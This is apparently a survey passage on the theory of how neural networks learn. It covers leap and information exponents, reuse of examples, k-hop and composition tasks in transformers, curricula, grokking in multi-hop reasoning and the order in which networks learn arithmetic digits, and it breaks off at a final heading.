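The product of six bits has a leap of 6 and would take about 10¹⁰ steps to learn. Adding just one intermediate term, x₁x₂x₃, reduces the leap to 3 and the estimate to 10,000 steps, and a full staircase reduces it to 100. A kernel method would need about 10¹² examples in all three cases, because the number it needs depends on the degree of the longest term.

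The largest leap accounts for most of the training time, but each leap can produce its own plateau. In one simulation, the target had four terms, which contained the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 of 100 bits. The error dropped separately as the network learned each term, in that order. Abbe and colleagues describe the waits before these drops as roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, which matches the prediction for leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5, though a simulation with a single value of d can't confirm the exponents. When they trained five-layer residual networks on a target with leap 3, the plateaus became more pronounced as d increased from 50 to 400.

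### One hidden direction

The exponent L − 1 comes from a calculation that is simplest when the target depends on a single direction of the input. Suppose x has d independent Gaussian entries and y = f(θ·x) plus noise, for an unknown unit vector θ. This is a single-index model. In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) studied a single neuron that outputs f(w·x), where f is the same function as in the target and w is also a unit vector. The overlap m = w·θ measures the neuron's progress. It is about 1/√d at a random start and 1 at a perfect solution.

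Hermite polynomials play the same role for Gaussian inputs as parities do for random bits, because any two of them are uncorrelated. The first four are z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3. After scaling each to variance 1, we can write f as a constant plus a sum of these polynomials with coefficients u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. The information exponent k* is the lowest degree with a nonzero coefficient.

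- z³ has k* = 1, because z³ = (z³ − 3z) + 3z.
- z² and |z| have k* = 2.
- z³ − 3z has k* = 3.

The inputs θ·x and w·x are Gaussian variables with correlation m. Their Hermite polynomials of the same degree j have correlation m^j, and those of different degrees are uncorrelated. Apart from the noise, the neuron's average squared error is therefore

2 Σ uⱼ² (1 − m^j)

Its slope with respect to m is a sum of terms proportional to uⱼ² · j · m^(j−1). While m is small, the term of lowest degree dominates, so the overlap grows at the rate

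dm/dt ≈ c · m^(k*−1)

for some constant c. This is the early growth of a product of k* parts that all start at 1/√d. For k* of at least 3, it takes a time of order (√d)^(k*−2) to escape.

Online SGD needs more examples than this time suggests, because each gradient comes from a single example. Over T steps with learning rate η, the random errors along θ add up to about η√T, which must not exceed the initial overlap of about 1/√d. But ηT must also reach the escape time (√d)^(k*−2). Dividing the second requirement by the first gives √T ≥ (√d)^(k*−1), so T must be at least about d^(k*−1). With d = 100 and k* = 3, for example, 10,000 steps with η = 0.001 are just enough, if we ignore constants and logarithms.

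Ben Arous and colleagues proved that online SGD needs about d examples for k* = 1 and, up to logarithmic factors, d^(k*−1) examples for k* of 2 or more. They also proved nearly matching lower bounds for the same algorithm. Once the overlap reaches any fixed size, the rest of training takes only order d examples, whatever k* is, so the initial search uses nearly all the data when k* is 2 or more.

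Their simulations with 3,000 dimensions illustrate the difference. Runs on z³ − 3z from a random start used 90 million examples and needed most of them to reach a noticeable overlap. When the overlap started at 0.5, the neuron converged quickly in runs of 1.5 million examples.

For Gaussian inputs, the leap counts each new variable as many times as its degree. The functions z³ − 3z and x₁x₂x₃ both have a leap of 3, although the first depends on one direction and the second on three. The information exponent describes only the start of training, while the leap also accounts for terms that become easier once the network has learned others.

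### What the proofs cover

Ben Arous and colleagues proved their results for a single neuron with a suitable activation function and a positive initial overlap. The staircase results apply to networks with many neurons, but not to ordinary networks trained in the usual way.

The 2021 proof shows that networks with sparse layers can learn staircases in time polynomial in d when trained with an unusual algorithm that updates individual weights. In experiments, more standard residual networks also learned staircases with SGD, but the proof does not cover them.

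The 2022 proofs cover wide two-layer networks trained on each example once, with small learning rates or very large batches. In this setting, a network can't learn a function from order d examples unless the function has the merged-staircase property. The property is also sufficient for almost every choice of coefficients. The general proof assumes that the first layer is trained before the second and that the activation is (1 + z)^N, where N is about 17 million for three relevant bits. Abbe and colleagues explain how to extend it to other smooth activations under a further technical condition.

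One exception is the function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, which has the merged-staircase property but stays the same if we swap x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄. When d is very large, every neuron gives x₁ and x₂ the same weight, and likewise x₃ and x₄, so the network can't include x₁x₃ without also including x₂x₃, which isn't in the target. Almost any change to the coefficients breaks this symmetry.

With Gaussian inputs, the leap also depends on the choice of axes. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ appears to have a leap of 1. If we write u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, it becomes

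√2·u + (u² − v²)/2

Here v appears only as a square, so the leap is 2. A fully connected network with random starting weights has no preferred axes, so the least favourable choice of axes determines how long learning takes.

The formula d^max(L−1, 1) remains a conjecture in general. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for Gaussian inputs and two-layer networks trained one layer at a time, with an extra step that keeps the weights from growing too large. Their proof mainly covers nested terms, such as x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅. They also proved lower bounds for correlational statistical query (CSQ) learners, which receive only noisy averages of y times a function of the input. The bounds are of order d^L for random bits and d^(L/2) for Gaussian inputs, but they don't directly apply to online SGD.

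After finding the relevant inputs, a network must still fit the function. In a simulation with Gaussian inputs and the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, a two-layer network quickly found all three inputs but struggled to fit the function. A five-layer network found a better fit sooner. The leap therefore predicts how long finding the relevant inputs takes better than it predicts the total training time.

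### Using the same examples twice

Abbe and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that reusing examples could reduce the number needed to about d^max(L/2, 1), but no further. Two papers disproved this in 2024. The conjecture failed because a second step on the same example can depend on the label in a way that a first step can't.

Suppose that a neuron starts with zero weights and takes a step on one example (x, y). Considering only the part of the gradient that involves the label, this changes its weights to ησ′(0)·y·x. If it sees the same example again, its input is now

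w·x = ησ′(0)·|x|²·y

The second step is therefore proportional to y · σ′(ησ′(0)|x|²y) · x. It contains a nonlinear function of the label, even though the loss is still the squared error. The learning rate has to be large enough for this nonlinearity to matter, since σ′ hardly changes if η|x|² is tiny. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) studies how the learning rate determines which exponent applies.

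Applying a nonlinear function to the label can create a linear correlation with the hidden direction when the label itself has none. For example, when y = z³ − 3z, with z = θ·x, the average of y·z is 3 − 3 = 0, so y has no linear correlation with the hidden direction θ. But the average of y³·z is 324. Cubing gives more weight to the largest labels, which have the same sign as z, and so lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1.

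Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, proved that two gradient steps on the same batch of on the order of d examples can find any direction that some polynomial function of the label reveals in this way. Their proof keeps the second layer fixed and guarantees substantial overlap with the direction, but not accurate predictions. In simulations with d = 5,000 and batches of 15,000 examples, a neuron found the direction of z³ − 3z in two steps when it reused the batch, but made no progress when each step used a new batch.

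Neither method found the direction of z⁴ − 6z² + 3 in a few steps. This function is even, so z and −z give the same label. Any function of the label is therefore also even and has no linear correlation with z.

Damian and colleagues defined the generative exponent in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024) as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains that it is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for other polynomials. It can be higher for other kinds of targets.

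Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, proved that a two-layer network can reach a low test error on any single-index polynomial with about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. Their version of SGD uses each batch twice and trains the layers separately, and the network's activation functions are specially chosen sums of Hermite polynomials. They also trained a more ordinary ReLU network of 1,024 neurons on z³ − 3z. Repeated steps on one set of about d examples reached a low error, while online SGD found no substantial overlap with the target direction even after on the order of d² examples.

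The table compares the resources needed, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and g denotes the generative exponent. A smoothed loss averages the loss over nearby weights, which makes the weak initial signal easier to follow.

| Method | Examples | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 with d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Online SGD | d^max(k*−1, 1) | 1,000,000 |
| Online SGD on a smoothed loss | d^max(k*/2, 1) | 10,000 |
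| SGD that uses each batch twice | d^max(g−1, 1) | 100 |
| Best possible SQ learner | d^max(g/2, 1) | 100 |

### Several hidden directions

A multi-index model depends on several unknown directions, which may become detectable at different stages. *The Generative Leap* (2025) extends the generative exponent to this case. One first finds the directions that some transformation of the label makes easiest to detect, then treats them as known and looks for the next ones. The generative leap is the highest exponent that any stage requires. If the leap is G, an efficient learner needs about d^max(G/2, 1) examples, and a purpose-built algorithm can succeed with that many.

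According to *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025), almost all common multi-index models have a generative leap of at most 2, so order d examples are enough in principle. The paper's result for neural networks also requires that a single transformation of the label reveal all the directions together, which excludes targets that a network has to learn in stages. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) proposes a separate exponent for the effect of noise, and notes that rigorous results are still scarce for models whose directions interact.

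The older exponents remain useful when training uses each example only once, with the squared error and small steps. Under those conditions, a high information exponent or a large leap predicts a long plateau, but gradient descent may need fewer examples when it can reuse them.

Transforming the labels doesn't help with pure parity. Each label is either +1 or −1, so every function of it is a constant plus a multiple of the label. The SQ bounds on parity therefore still apply.

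It is less clear which exponents are relevant to real data. The theorems assume independent examples with independent inputs. Dandi and colleagues suggest that their analysis may also apply when examples in different batches are correlated, as they often are in real datasets. If so, a network might get some of the benefit of reusing examples even when it sees each one only once.

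## Chained lookups: why composing many functions is hard to learn

A parity is hard to learn even though a network can compute it in one step. Some skills also have compositional depth, because each lookup in a chain needs the result of the one before. A network may be able to compute such a chain even if gradient descent can't find the weights that do so. The number of layers a transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length, but the amount of training needed to learn the chain from final answers alone can grow exponentially.

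### Doubling the length at each layer

An induction circuit does a single lookup: it finds the last earlier occurrence of the current token and returns the token that followed. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, chain k of these lookups together and call the result the k-hop induction task. Take the sequence

D E C D B C A B A

One hop from the final A leads to the B in position 8, which follows the earlier A. The next hop goes back to the previous B and leads to the C after it, in position 6. A third hop leads to the D in position 4 and a fourth to the E in position 2, so the 4-hop answer is E.

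Following the links one at a time would take one layer per hop. Sanford and colleagues prove that ⌊log₂k⌋ + 2 single-head layers are enough for k hops. For k = 4, that is four layers. The table shows what each layer finds at four of the positions.

| Layer | Finds | Position 9 (A) | Position 8 (B) | Position 6 (C) | Position 4 (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Previous token | B | A | B | C |
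| 2 | One hop back | 8 (B) | 6 (C) | 4 (D) | 2 (E) |
| 3 | Two hops back | 6 (C) | 4 (D) | 2 (E) | none |
| 4 | Four hops back | 2 (E) | none | none | none |

The first two layers are an ordinary induction circuit. In layer 3, position 9 attends to position 8, which layer 2 has already linked to position 6. In layer 4, it attends to position 6 and copies that position's two-hop link, which leads to E. This works because all positions follow their links in parallel, before the network has computed which links the final token will use. If k isn't a power of two, the network combines powers of two that add up to k, such as 4 + 1 for five hops. Four layers are therefore enough for any k up to 7, and eleven are enough for a thousand hops.

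A much shallower transformer probably can't do it. Sanford and colleagues show that depth must grow in proportion to log k if the network is narrow compared with k and k grows as a power of the context length, no faster than the square root of that length. The proof relies on a widely believed conjecture about computers that have little memory and exchange messages in rounds. A recurrent network, which reads its input one token at a time, needs at least k layers or a width of order N/k⁶ for a context of N tokens.

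These results concern which weights exist, not whether training finds them. Sanford and colleagues also trained transformers with two to six layers on a random mixture of 0 to 16 hops, in sequences of 100 tokens drawn from four letters. The two-layer network learned only the one-hop task and the trivial zero-hop task. Networks with three, four, five and six layers did well on up to 2, 4, 8 and 16 hops respectively. Each extra layer doubled the longest chain they could follow, as in the construction. In principle, though, three, four and five layers are enough for 3, 7 and 15 hops. In the four-layer network, attention on the 4-hop task resembled the table. Heads in layers 2 and 3 followed one-hop links, and layer 4 used the resulting two-hop links.

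The evidence for the resemblance comes only from attention patterns, and no intervention tested it. A network with more layers than it needs may also not double at all. A six-layer network trained on only 1,000 sequences seems to have learned three hops by following one link in each of its last three layers. All these networks saw short chains alongside long ones, so their success doesn't show that a network could learn 16 hops from 16-hop examples alone.

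### Chains with hidden links

The k-hop task has a single fixed rule, which makes it awkward for studying how hard learning is. A lower bound needs many possible targets, so that the learner has to find out which one produced the data. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, therefore hide half of the links. Their k-fold composition task uses 2k permutations of N elements. The input contains k of them, σ₁ to σ_k, which are new and random in every example, along with a starting element x. The other k, π₁ to π_k, stay the same throughout training and never appear in the input. The answer is

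σ_k(π_k(⋯ σ₂(π₂(σ₁(π₁(x)))) ⋯))

Suppose N = 3, k = 2 and x = 1. If π₁ sends 1 to 2, σ₁ sends 2 to 3, π₂ sends 3 to 1 and σ₂ sends 1 to 2, the answer is 2. The learner sees σ₁, σ₂, the input 1 and the answer 2, and has to work out π₁ and π₂ from many such examples.

The mixture of given and hidden links is meant to resemble questions that require both a text and background knowledge. If a text says that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, a reader must know that quarterback is a football position to work out when John plays.

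### Why final answers reveal so little

Suppose that a learner guesses all k hidden permutations, and that guess i sends mᵢ of the N elements to the right place. Wang, Nichani and colleagues derive how often the guessed chain gives the right answer. Their formula can be written as

accuracy = 1/N + ((N − 1)/N) · c₁c₂⋯c_k, where cᵢ = (mᵢ − 1)/(N − 1)

The first term is the accuracy of random guessing, and any accuracy above that is a product over the k permutations, as in the product model. A perfect guess has cᵢ = 1. A random permutation gets one element right on average, and a guess with exactly one right element has cᵢ = 0, which makes the product zero however good the other guesses are.

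With five elements, a guess that is correct except for one swapped pair has cᵢ = ½. If every guess is this good, accuracy is 25% in a 4-fold task and 20.001% in a 16-fold task, compared with 20% by chance. But once all but one of the permutations are right, accuracy is m/N, so each further correct element of the last one raises it by 1/N. This makes the last part easy to learn, as in the clamping experiments.

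A statistical query learner, which receives only noisy averages, can hardly detect differences this small. The proof uses a large set of targets, any two of which differ substantially in at least half of their hidden permutations. The correlation between any two targets is then exponentially small in k, so each query can rule out only a few of them. To get its error below some constant, the learner needs N^Ω(k) queries or averages accurate to within N^−Ω(k), where Ω(k) means at least a fixed multiple of k. Averages that accurate require exponentially many examples, so either the number of queries or the number of examples must grow exponentially with k. As with parity, extending this bound to gradient descent is a heuristic step.

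The examples contain enough information to identify the hidden permutations. Five elements have 120 permutations, so sixteen hidden ones allow 120¹⁶ combinations. Each answer distinguishes at most five cases, so even a learner with unlimited computing power needs at least 48 examples to identify the right combination. For k hidden permutations of N elements, about Nk examples are enough for such a learner, ignoring logarithmic factors.

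### An untrained layer blocks the layers above it

The bound applies to any network, even one that could easily compute the answer. Wang, Nichani and colleagues construct a transformer that solves the task in log₂k + 1 layers when k is a power of two. Its input has kN tokens, and token (i, j) records that σᵢ sends j to σᵢ(j). In the first layer, position (i, j) attends to token (i, πᵢ(j)) and copies σᵢ(πᵢ(j)), so that layer's attention weights store the hidden permutations. Each later layer joins two chains of equal length, as in the k-hop construction. Because each token already contains both ends of its link, the network needs no previous-token head, which saves a layer.

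Training starts with all the attention weights at zero, so every layer averages over all kN tokens. Each σᵢ is a permutation, so its N tokens contain every element exactly once, and the average is the same whatever the input. An untrained layer above the trained ones therefore adds the same uninformative vector at every position. The layer above it has to learn which position to read, but it would copy the same thing from all of them, so moving its attention doesn't change the output. The gradient is therefore zero for that layer and every layer above it.

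If all the training examples are k-fold, with k at least 2, the first layer has no useful signal either. The loss depends only on what the top layer retrieves, and the top layer is still averaging over everything, so at the start of training the gradient averaged over the data is zero for every attention layer. A different initialization shouldn't make the task easy, because the statistical query bound doesn't depend on the starting weights.

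### Learning from shorter chains

One-hop examples give the first layer its own signal. For a query at (i, j), the answer is σᵢ(πᵢ(j)), which appears exactly once among the tokens of every permutation in the input. In σᵢ, it is always at position πᵢ(j), while in the other permutations its position varies randomly between examples. Averaging the gradient over many examples cancels the contributions from the random positions and leaves the contribution from the correct one. The resulting signal is weak, of order 1/(k²N²) times the initial size of the output weights, but it shrinks only as a power of k.

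One large gradient step then concentrates almost all of the first layer's attention on the right tokens. The second layer can now read correct one-hop results, and two-hop examples give it the same kind of signal. Wang, Nichani and colleagues prove that a curriculum of 1, 2, 4, …, k hops, with one stage for each layer, learns the whole task from about k⁴N⁶ examples per stage, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For k = 16 and N = 5, that is about a billion examples, which is far from practical. But doubling k multiplies this number by only 16, whereas it would square a number of the form N^(ck).

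Their second theorem covers training without the schedule, using all the chain lengths 1, 2, 4, …, k from the beginning and summing their losses. At the first step, only the first layer has a gradient, which comes from the one-hop examples. That step makes the first layer's output informative, so at the second step the second layer has a gradient from the two-hop examples, and so on. Longer chains have no effect until the output of the layers below is informative. Training on the mixture therefore produces the same order of learning as the curriculum, with the same bound on the number of examples.

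This description is slightly idealized. A softmax never puts all of its attention on one token, so later layers receive small updates before it is their turn to learn, and earlier layers keep changing after they have learned. With such large steps, these errors could build up from layer to layer. The proof controls them by making the first layer's attention extremely sharp, which requires a learning rate larger by only a logarithmic factor.

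The argument also suggests that a gap in the mixture would hinder learning. Without two-hop examples, the second layer would have no gradient after the first layer had learned, so the layers above it couldn't learn either. The theorems don't cover this case, and a standard network might learn despite the gap.

Theorems about other kinds of chains support the same conclusion. According to *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025), the useful signal shrinks exponentially with depth when a transformer trains directly on the full reasoning task, but not when the depth increases in stages. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) considers learners that must predict the state reached after T steps. If a base learner can already make some progress on predicting the next state, the number of examples and queries that the paper's compositional curriculum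 needs grows more slowly than any power of T.

### Tests and restrictions

In the first of three experiments, Wang, Nichani and colleagues trained a five-layer network on the curriculum for k = 16 and N = 5. The loss for each chain length fell to zero after the corresponding stage, and the final network solved the 16-fold task perfectly. In the second, a four-layer network learned the 8-fold task from a mixture of 1-, 2-, 4- and 8-hop examples. Both networks had exactly the architecture, starting weights and training procedure of the theorems, so these runs mainly confirm that the theorems describe actual training at small sizes.

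The third experiment is more relevant to ordinary networks because it used a standard transformer encoder with learned embeddings, MLPs and normalization layers, trained with Adam. Each token contained only the element σᵢ(j), and a number at the start of the sequence gave the required chain length. The network learned 4-fold composition from 100,000 examples divided evenly among 1, 2 and 4 hops, but failed when all the examples were 4-fold. This contrast matches the theory's prediction, but the experiment showed it at only one small value of k, and the failed run might have succeeded with much longer training.

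The theorems cover a heavily simplified network with one attention head per layer, no MLPs, and a single matrix for the query and key weights. Each layer's attention learns its pattern in one very large step, whereas ordinary training takes many small ones. Each chain length has its own output weights, which are applied to the result of one particular layer. One-hop examples therefore train the first layer directly, without passing through the layers above.

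The value matrices, which determine what each head copies, are fixed from the start at the pattern the solution needs. They hold no information about the hidden permutations, but a real network would have to learn them too. Wang, Nichani and colleagues show that if these matrices started at zero, their average gradient would also be zero, so learning them would require different starting weights or different data. Singh and colleagues found that copying has to develop alongside the other parts of an induction circuit, so this simplification may remove part of the difficulty.

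Finally, the network isn't a decoder, the type of transformer used in most language models, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. A decoder can do the doubling in the k-hop task because every link leads backwards. In the k-fold construction, a position has to read from permutations that come later in the input. For any fixed number L, a decoder with L layers can't efficiently represent compositions of L functions. Wang, Nichani and colleagues point out that this known limit doesn't apply to their setting, which they call cross-attention.

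## How transformers learn multi-hop reasoning in practice

A language model stores many facts in its weights, so it may have to chain facts that aren't in its input. To complete "Barack's wife was born in", it must recall that Barack's wife is Michelle (the bridge entity) and then that Michelle was born in 1964. It can't look up the birth year until it has found Michelle. In the k-hop task, by contrast, all positions could follow their links at once because every link was in the input.

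In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Wang, Yue and colleagues traced both lookups in an eight-layer transformer. Each question had three tokens: an entity, a first relation and a second relation. The researchers decoded the network's activations into tokens and swapped in activations from other questions to see which ones changed the answer. By layer 5, the position of the first relation contained the bridge entity, while the position of the second relation still contained that relation. Later layers combined the two to find the answer.

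The lower layers therefore have to store the fact about Barack's wife, and the upper layers the fact about Michelle's birth. If a fact is the first step in some questions and the second step in others, the network needs a copy in both the lower and upper layers. The lower copy is enough to complete "Michelle was born in", so simple statements like this do little to train the upper copy. Two-hop questions can train it, but only if the bridge entity reaches the upper layers.

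### Generalization long after memorization

Wang, Yue and colleagues made up 2,000 entities and 40,000 random facts, each linking one entity to another through one of 200 relations. They trained the network on all the facts and on a sample of two-hop questions. These questions used 95% of the facts, so the other 5% appeared in training only as single statements.

With 7.2 training questions per fact, the network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. By then, it had never answered more than 9.2% of new questions about the same facts correctly. Its accuracy on new questions approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call such late generalization grokking. During this delay, the network already answers its training questions correctly, so to generalize it has to replace a solution that works on them.

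The model learned the second hop late. The bridge entity was readable in layer 5 throughout the delay, but at first it had little effect on the answer. Its effect grew as the upper layers learned to use it.

Wang, Yue and colleagues explain the switch by how much each solution has to store. Memorizing means storing 40,000 facts and 273,600 answers, about 314,000 items in total, whereas storing two copies of every fact takes at most 80,000. Weight decay favours the smaller solution, and stronger weight decay did bring the switch forward. With 18 questions per fact, memorizing would take about 724,000 items, and the network reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data. Changing the number of entities had no comparable effect when the number of questions per fact stayed the same.

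"Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners" concludes that the ratio of questions to facts matters more than the amount of data. Each fact used in the questions can be followed by only about 19 others as the second step, so a ratio of 7.2 covers 38% of all possible questions and a ratio of 18 covers about 95%. Every entity had 20 facts whatever the size of the dataset, so these experiments can't separate the effect of the ratio from that of coverage.

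### Facts that the network has never combined

Even after 2 million steps, the network couldn't answer questions that combined two facts from the remaining 5%. It still found the bridge entity, but its upper layers hadn't stored the second fact, because no training question had needed it there.

A second task, in which the network had to compare an attribute of two entities, such as their ages, supports this explanation. The network looked up both values at the same time in the same lower layers, so one copy of each fact was enough. It again generalized late, but this time it also succeeded with facts it had seen only as single statements. The failure therefore seems to come from having to use two facts in sequence, not simply from having to use two facts.

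Later work confirms that the second hop is the weak point. In *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025), networks could answer a two-hop question even if its first fact had never appeared in two-hop training questions, as long as the second fact had. With three hops, they succeeded only if every fact after the first had appeared in multi-hop training questions. The paper attributes the success of the first hop to overlap with other training facts, which gives the bridge entity a representation that the upper layers can use. Without this overlap, the first hop failed as well. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds the same asymmetry and concludes that the upper layers mostly turn finished results into outputs.

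One remedy is to run the same layers more than once, so that a single copy of a fact can serve both hops. When Wang, Yue and colleagues gave the last four layers the same weights as the first four, the network learned to answer questions about facts it had never combined, though much more slowly than it learned to answer other new questions. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) applied a block of four layers up to eight times, using the same amount of training data as the original experiment. It reports that sharing weights was enough to produce this kind of generalization.

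*DiscoLoop* (2026) reports less encouraging results for a basic looped transformer, which made two passes but was far from perfectly accurate on new questions. It did worst on a second set of facts for which the training data contained no two-hop questions. One possible reason is that this network had only two training questions per fact in the first set, compared with 7.2. The first pass may also output the bridge entity in a form that the lower layers can't use. The looped design in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* is meant to prevent this by aligning intermediate results with ordinary inputs, and it improved generalization on symbolic and natural-language tasks.

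Looping may not be necessary. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that smaller initial weights or stronger weight decay restored much of the missing performance on datasets where the paper's main method was no longer enough. During training, the network's representation of a pair such as "Barack's wife" moved closer to its representation of "Michelle", and test accuracy rose as the two aligned. A standard GPT-2 model showed no such alignment.

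### What an additional hop costs

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how much data transformers need for longer chains. They arranged 500 people in five groups of 100 and used 20 relations, such as "teacher" and "instructor", to link each person to people in the next group. They trained small GPT-2 models on all the facts and on questions with two, three or four hops. The table shows the smallest number of training questions they tried that gave more than 80% accuracy on new questions.

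| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Accuracy on four-hop questions jumped from 6.3% with a million training questions to 100% with two million. Each extra hop required about ten times as much data, although the increase from two hops to three may be larger, because the researchers didn't try fewer than 20,000 two-hop questions. They trained for only 20,000 to 40,000 steps, so some of the networks that failed might have generalized later, as in the grokking experiments.

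Yao and colleagues attribute the need for so much training data mainly to the number of possible combinations of relations. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, 20,000 questions were enough for the network to learn four-hop reasoning. But the first two steps then always led from a given person to the same other person, so the network could learn them as a single fact, which effectively shortens the chain. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of the number of combinations from that of the number of steps.

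In the successful four-hop network, the bridge entities appeared one after another in successive layers, all at the last position. Changing the first one there had the most effect in layer 1, and changing the second had an effect mainly in layers 2 and 3. The positions between the person's name and the last position could also attend to the name, but they contained little information about the bridge entities, and changing their activations had no effect on the answer.

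Yao and colleagues also prove that for some sets of relations, the number of layers must be at least

k / (8pdH)

where p is the number of bits per activation, d the width and H the number of heads. The proof assumes that attention doesn't depend on the person named. The bound grows linearly with k, but with 16 bits and the width and heads of the smallest GPT-2, the denominator is about 1.2 million. It therefore has no practical force for four hops, where the evidence for layer-by-layer lookup comes from the experiments.

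An extra hop may add less difficulty when the facts are in the input. In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) trained transformers to follow chains of random vectors, with new chains in every example. When the only target was the end of a three-step chain, none of the networks, which had one to eight layers, learned the task within 10,000 training steps. Their error stayed above 0.7, compared with 1 for always answering zero. Networks that were also trained to predict the intermediate results could learn even five-step chains if they had enough layers.

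Muşat then followed a 24-layer network as it learned four steps with these extra targets. The loss fell slowly for about 450 of the 800 epochs until an induction circuit for the first step emerged. A head in the next layer soon reused this circuit for the second step, and two more heads later added the third and fourth steps. In this task, a new head only has to find where to read the next result, whereas following a chain of stored facts also requires another copy of the facts in a higher layer. This could explain why the later steps took relatively little training, but Muşat followed the process in only one network of this size, and the fourth step took much longer to appear than the third.

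Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, studied a different kind of depth. They trained transformers on artificial worlds in which actions lead from one state to another. In one world, moving forward and then right leads to the same state as moving right and then forward. Suppose that the network has seen three moves:

- forward from state 1 to state 0
- right from state 0 to state 2
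- right from state 1 to state 3

Forward must then lead from state 3 to state 2, even if the network has never seen this move. The move's proof depth is 1, because it follows directly from moves in the training data. If one of the three moves were also missing and the network had to infer it first, the proof depth would be 2.

| Proof depth | Steps to reach half of final accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26,000 |
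| 2 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 102,000 |
| 4 | 236,000 |
| 5–8 | 364,000–376,000 |

Up to depth 4, each extra level roughly doubled the time taken to reach half of final accuracy, but this pattern did not continue at greater depths. That threshold was also easier to reach for the deepest moves, because their accuracy levelled off at only about 20%.

The measurements are for networks that were given a starting state and up to four actions and had to predict the state after each action. Networks that were also given the intermediate states learned the moves they were trained on but couldn't infer new ones at any depth.

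A network that has learned a move can produce its result in one step, so proof depth is not the same as the number of hops in a question. The order of learning still seems to reflect real dependence between the moves. Of the moves the network inferred correctly, only 3% appeared before the moves they depended on. The figure was 11% when Detkov and Thomson shuffled the moves within each depth to break these dependencies while preserving the timing.

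### Why length sometimes doesn't matter

*Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe, 2025) reports almost no extra delay in learning longer chains. The task was based on a game called Alchemy, in which potions change the features of a stone. The eight possible stones in each round form the corners of a cube, and each potion moves a stone along one edge. The input listed the effect of every potion on every stone it could change, and the network had to predict the result of applying two to five potions in a row.

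The network first learned to choose one of the eight stones in the current round, then one reachable in the given number of moves, and finally the right one. These stages came at about the same times for all four sequence lengths. Saha and colleagues analysed only runs that reached nearly perfect accuracy, so they may have left out failures that were more common for some lengths.

Because of the cube's structure, a network could find the answer from at most three potions, without working out any of the intermediate stones. Potions come in three pairs, one for each direction of the cube, and the two potions in a pair have opposite effects. A given potion always leaves the stone on the same face of the cube, so the last potion used from each pair determines the stone's final position in that direction. If a pair isn't used, the stone's position in that direction doesn't change. It isn't clear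 that the trained networks used this shortcut, but because it exists, a five-potion question needn't have a compositional depth of five.

Longer potion sequences did slow learning in the reverse task, where the input showed only the results of several potions at a time and the question asked about a single potion. The delay came mostly from the stage at which the network identified the four stones that a potion could produce. Part of the delay may come from the search for the relevant potions, since longer sequences contain more potions that are irrelevant to the question.

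### Learning the steps in a different order

People add numbers from right to left because each column may carry into the next. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits. The networks learned the digits of the answer from left to right, even when the output format put the units digit first. That format slowed learning overall.

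An example shows which digits are easy to predict:

349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740

The hundreds digits add up to 16, and the tens and units can add at most 396, so the thousands digit must be 1. The units digit of the answer is a ten-valued version of parity, because knowing only three of the four digits that determine it (9, 2, 2 and 7) doesn't help to predict it.

The network can start with the higher digits. To predict the thousands digit reliably, it has to estimate the carry from the hundreds column. Zhao and colleagues prove that once this carry is known, each number's hundreds digit becomes correlated with the hundreds digit of the answer. The same holds for the columns to the right, so the network gets a signal for one column at a time, much as in a staircase function.

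When the thousands digit of the answer was replaced with a random digit during training, the network failed to learn any of the lower digits, even after hundreds of thousands of steps. The same happened when the labels were correct but errors in the thousands digit didn't count towards the loss. Learning the lower digits therefore depended on learning the higher ones, whereas people adding by hand start with the lowest digit. The partial signals available in the data predict the network's learning order better than the by-hand procedure does.

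Some subskills develop in parallel because each has its own training signal. Networks trained to multiply a long number by a single digit learned the units digit and the leading digits of the product early and the middle digits later. The units digit depends on only two input digits, so it is easy to learn separately.

Subskills that develop together can also interfere with each other. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to compare two four-digit numbers. The networks first learned to compare the thousands digits, then temporarily got worse at that as they learned to answer "equal" when digits matched. In a sorting task, networks learned to compare several digit positions at once and sometimes combined the beginning of one number with the end of another.

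### Composing operations or memorizing pairs

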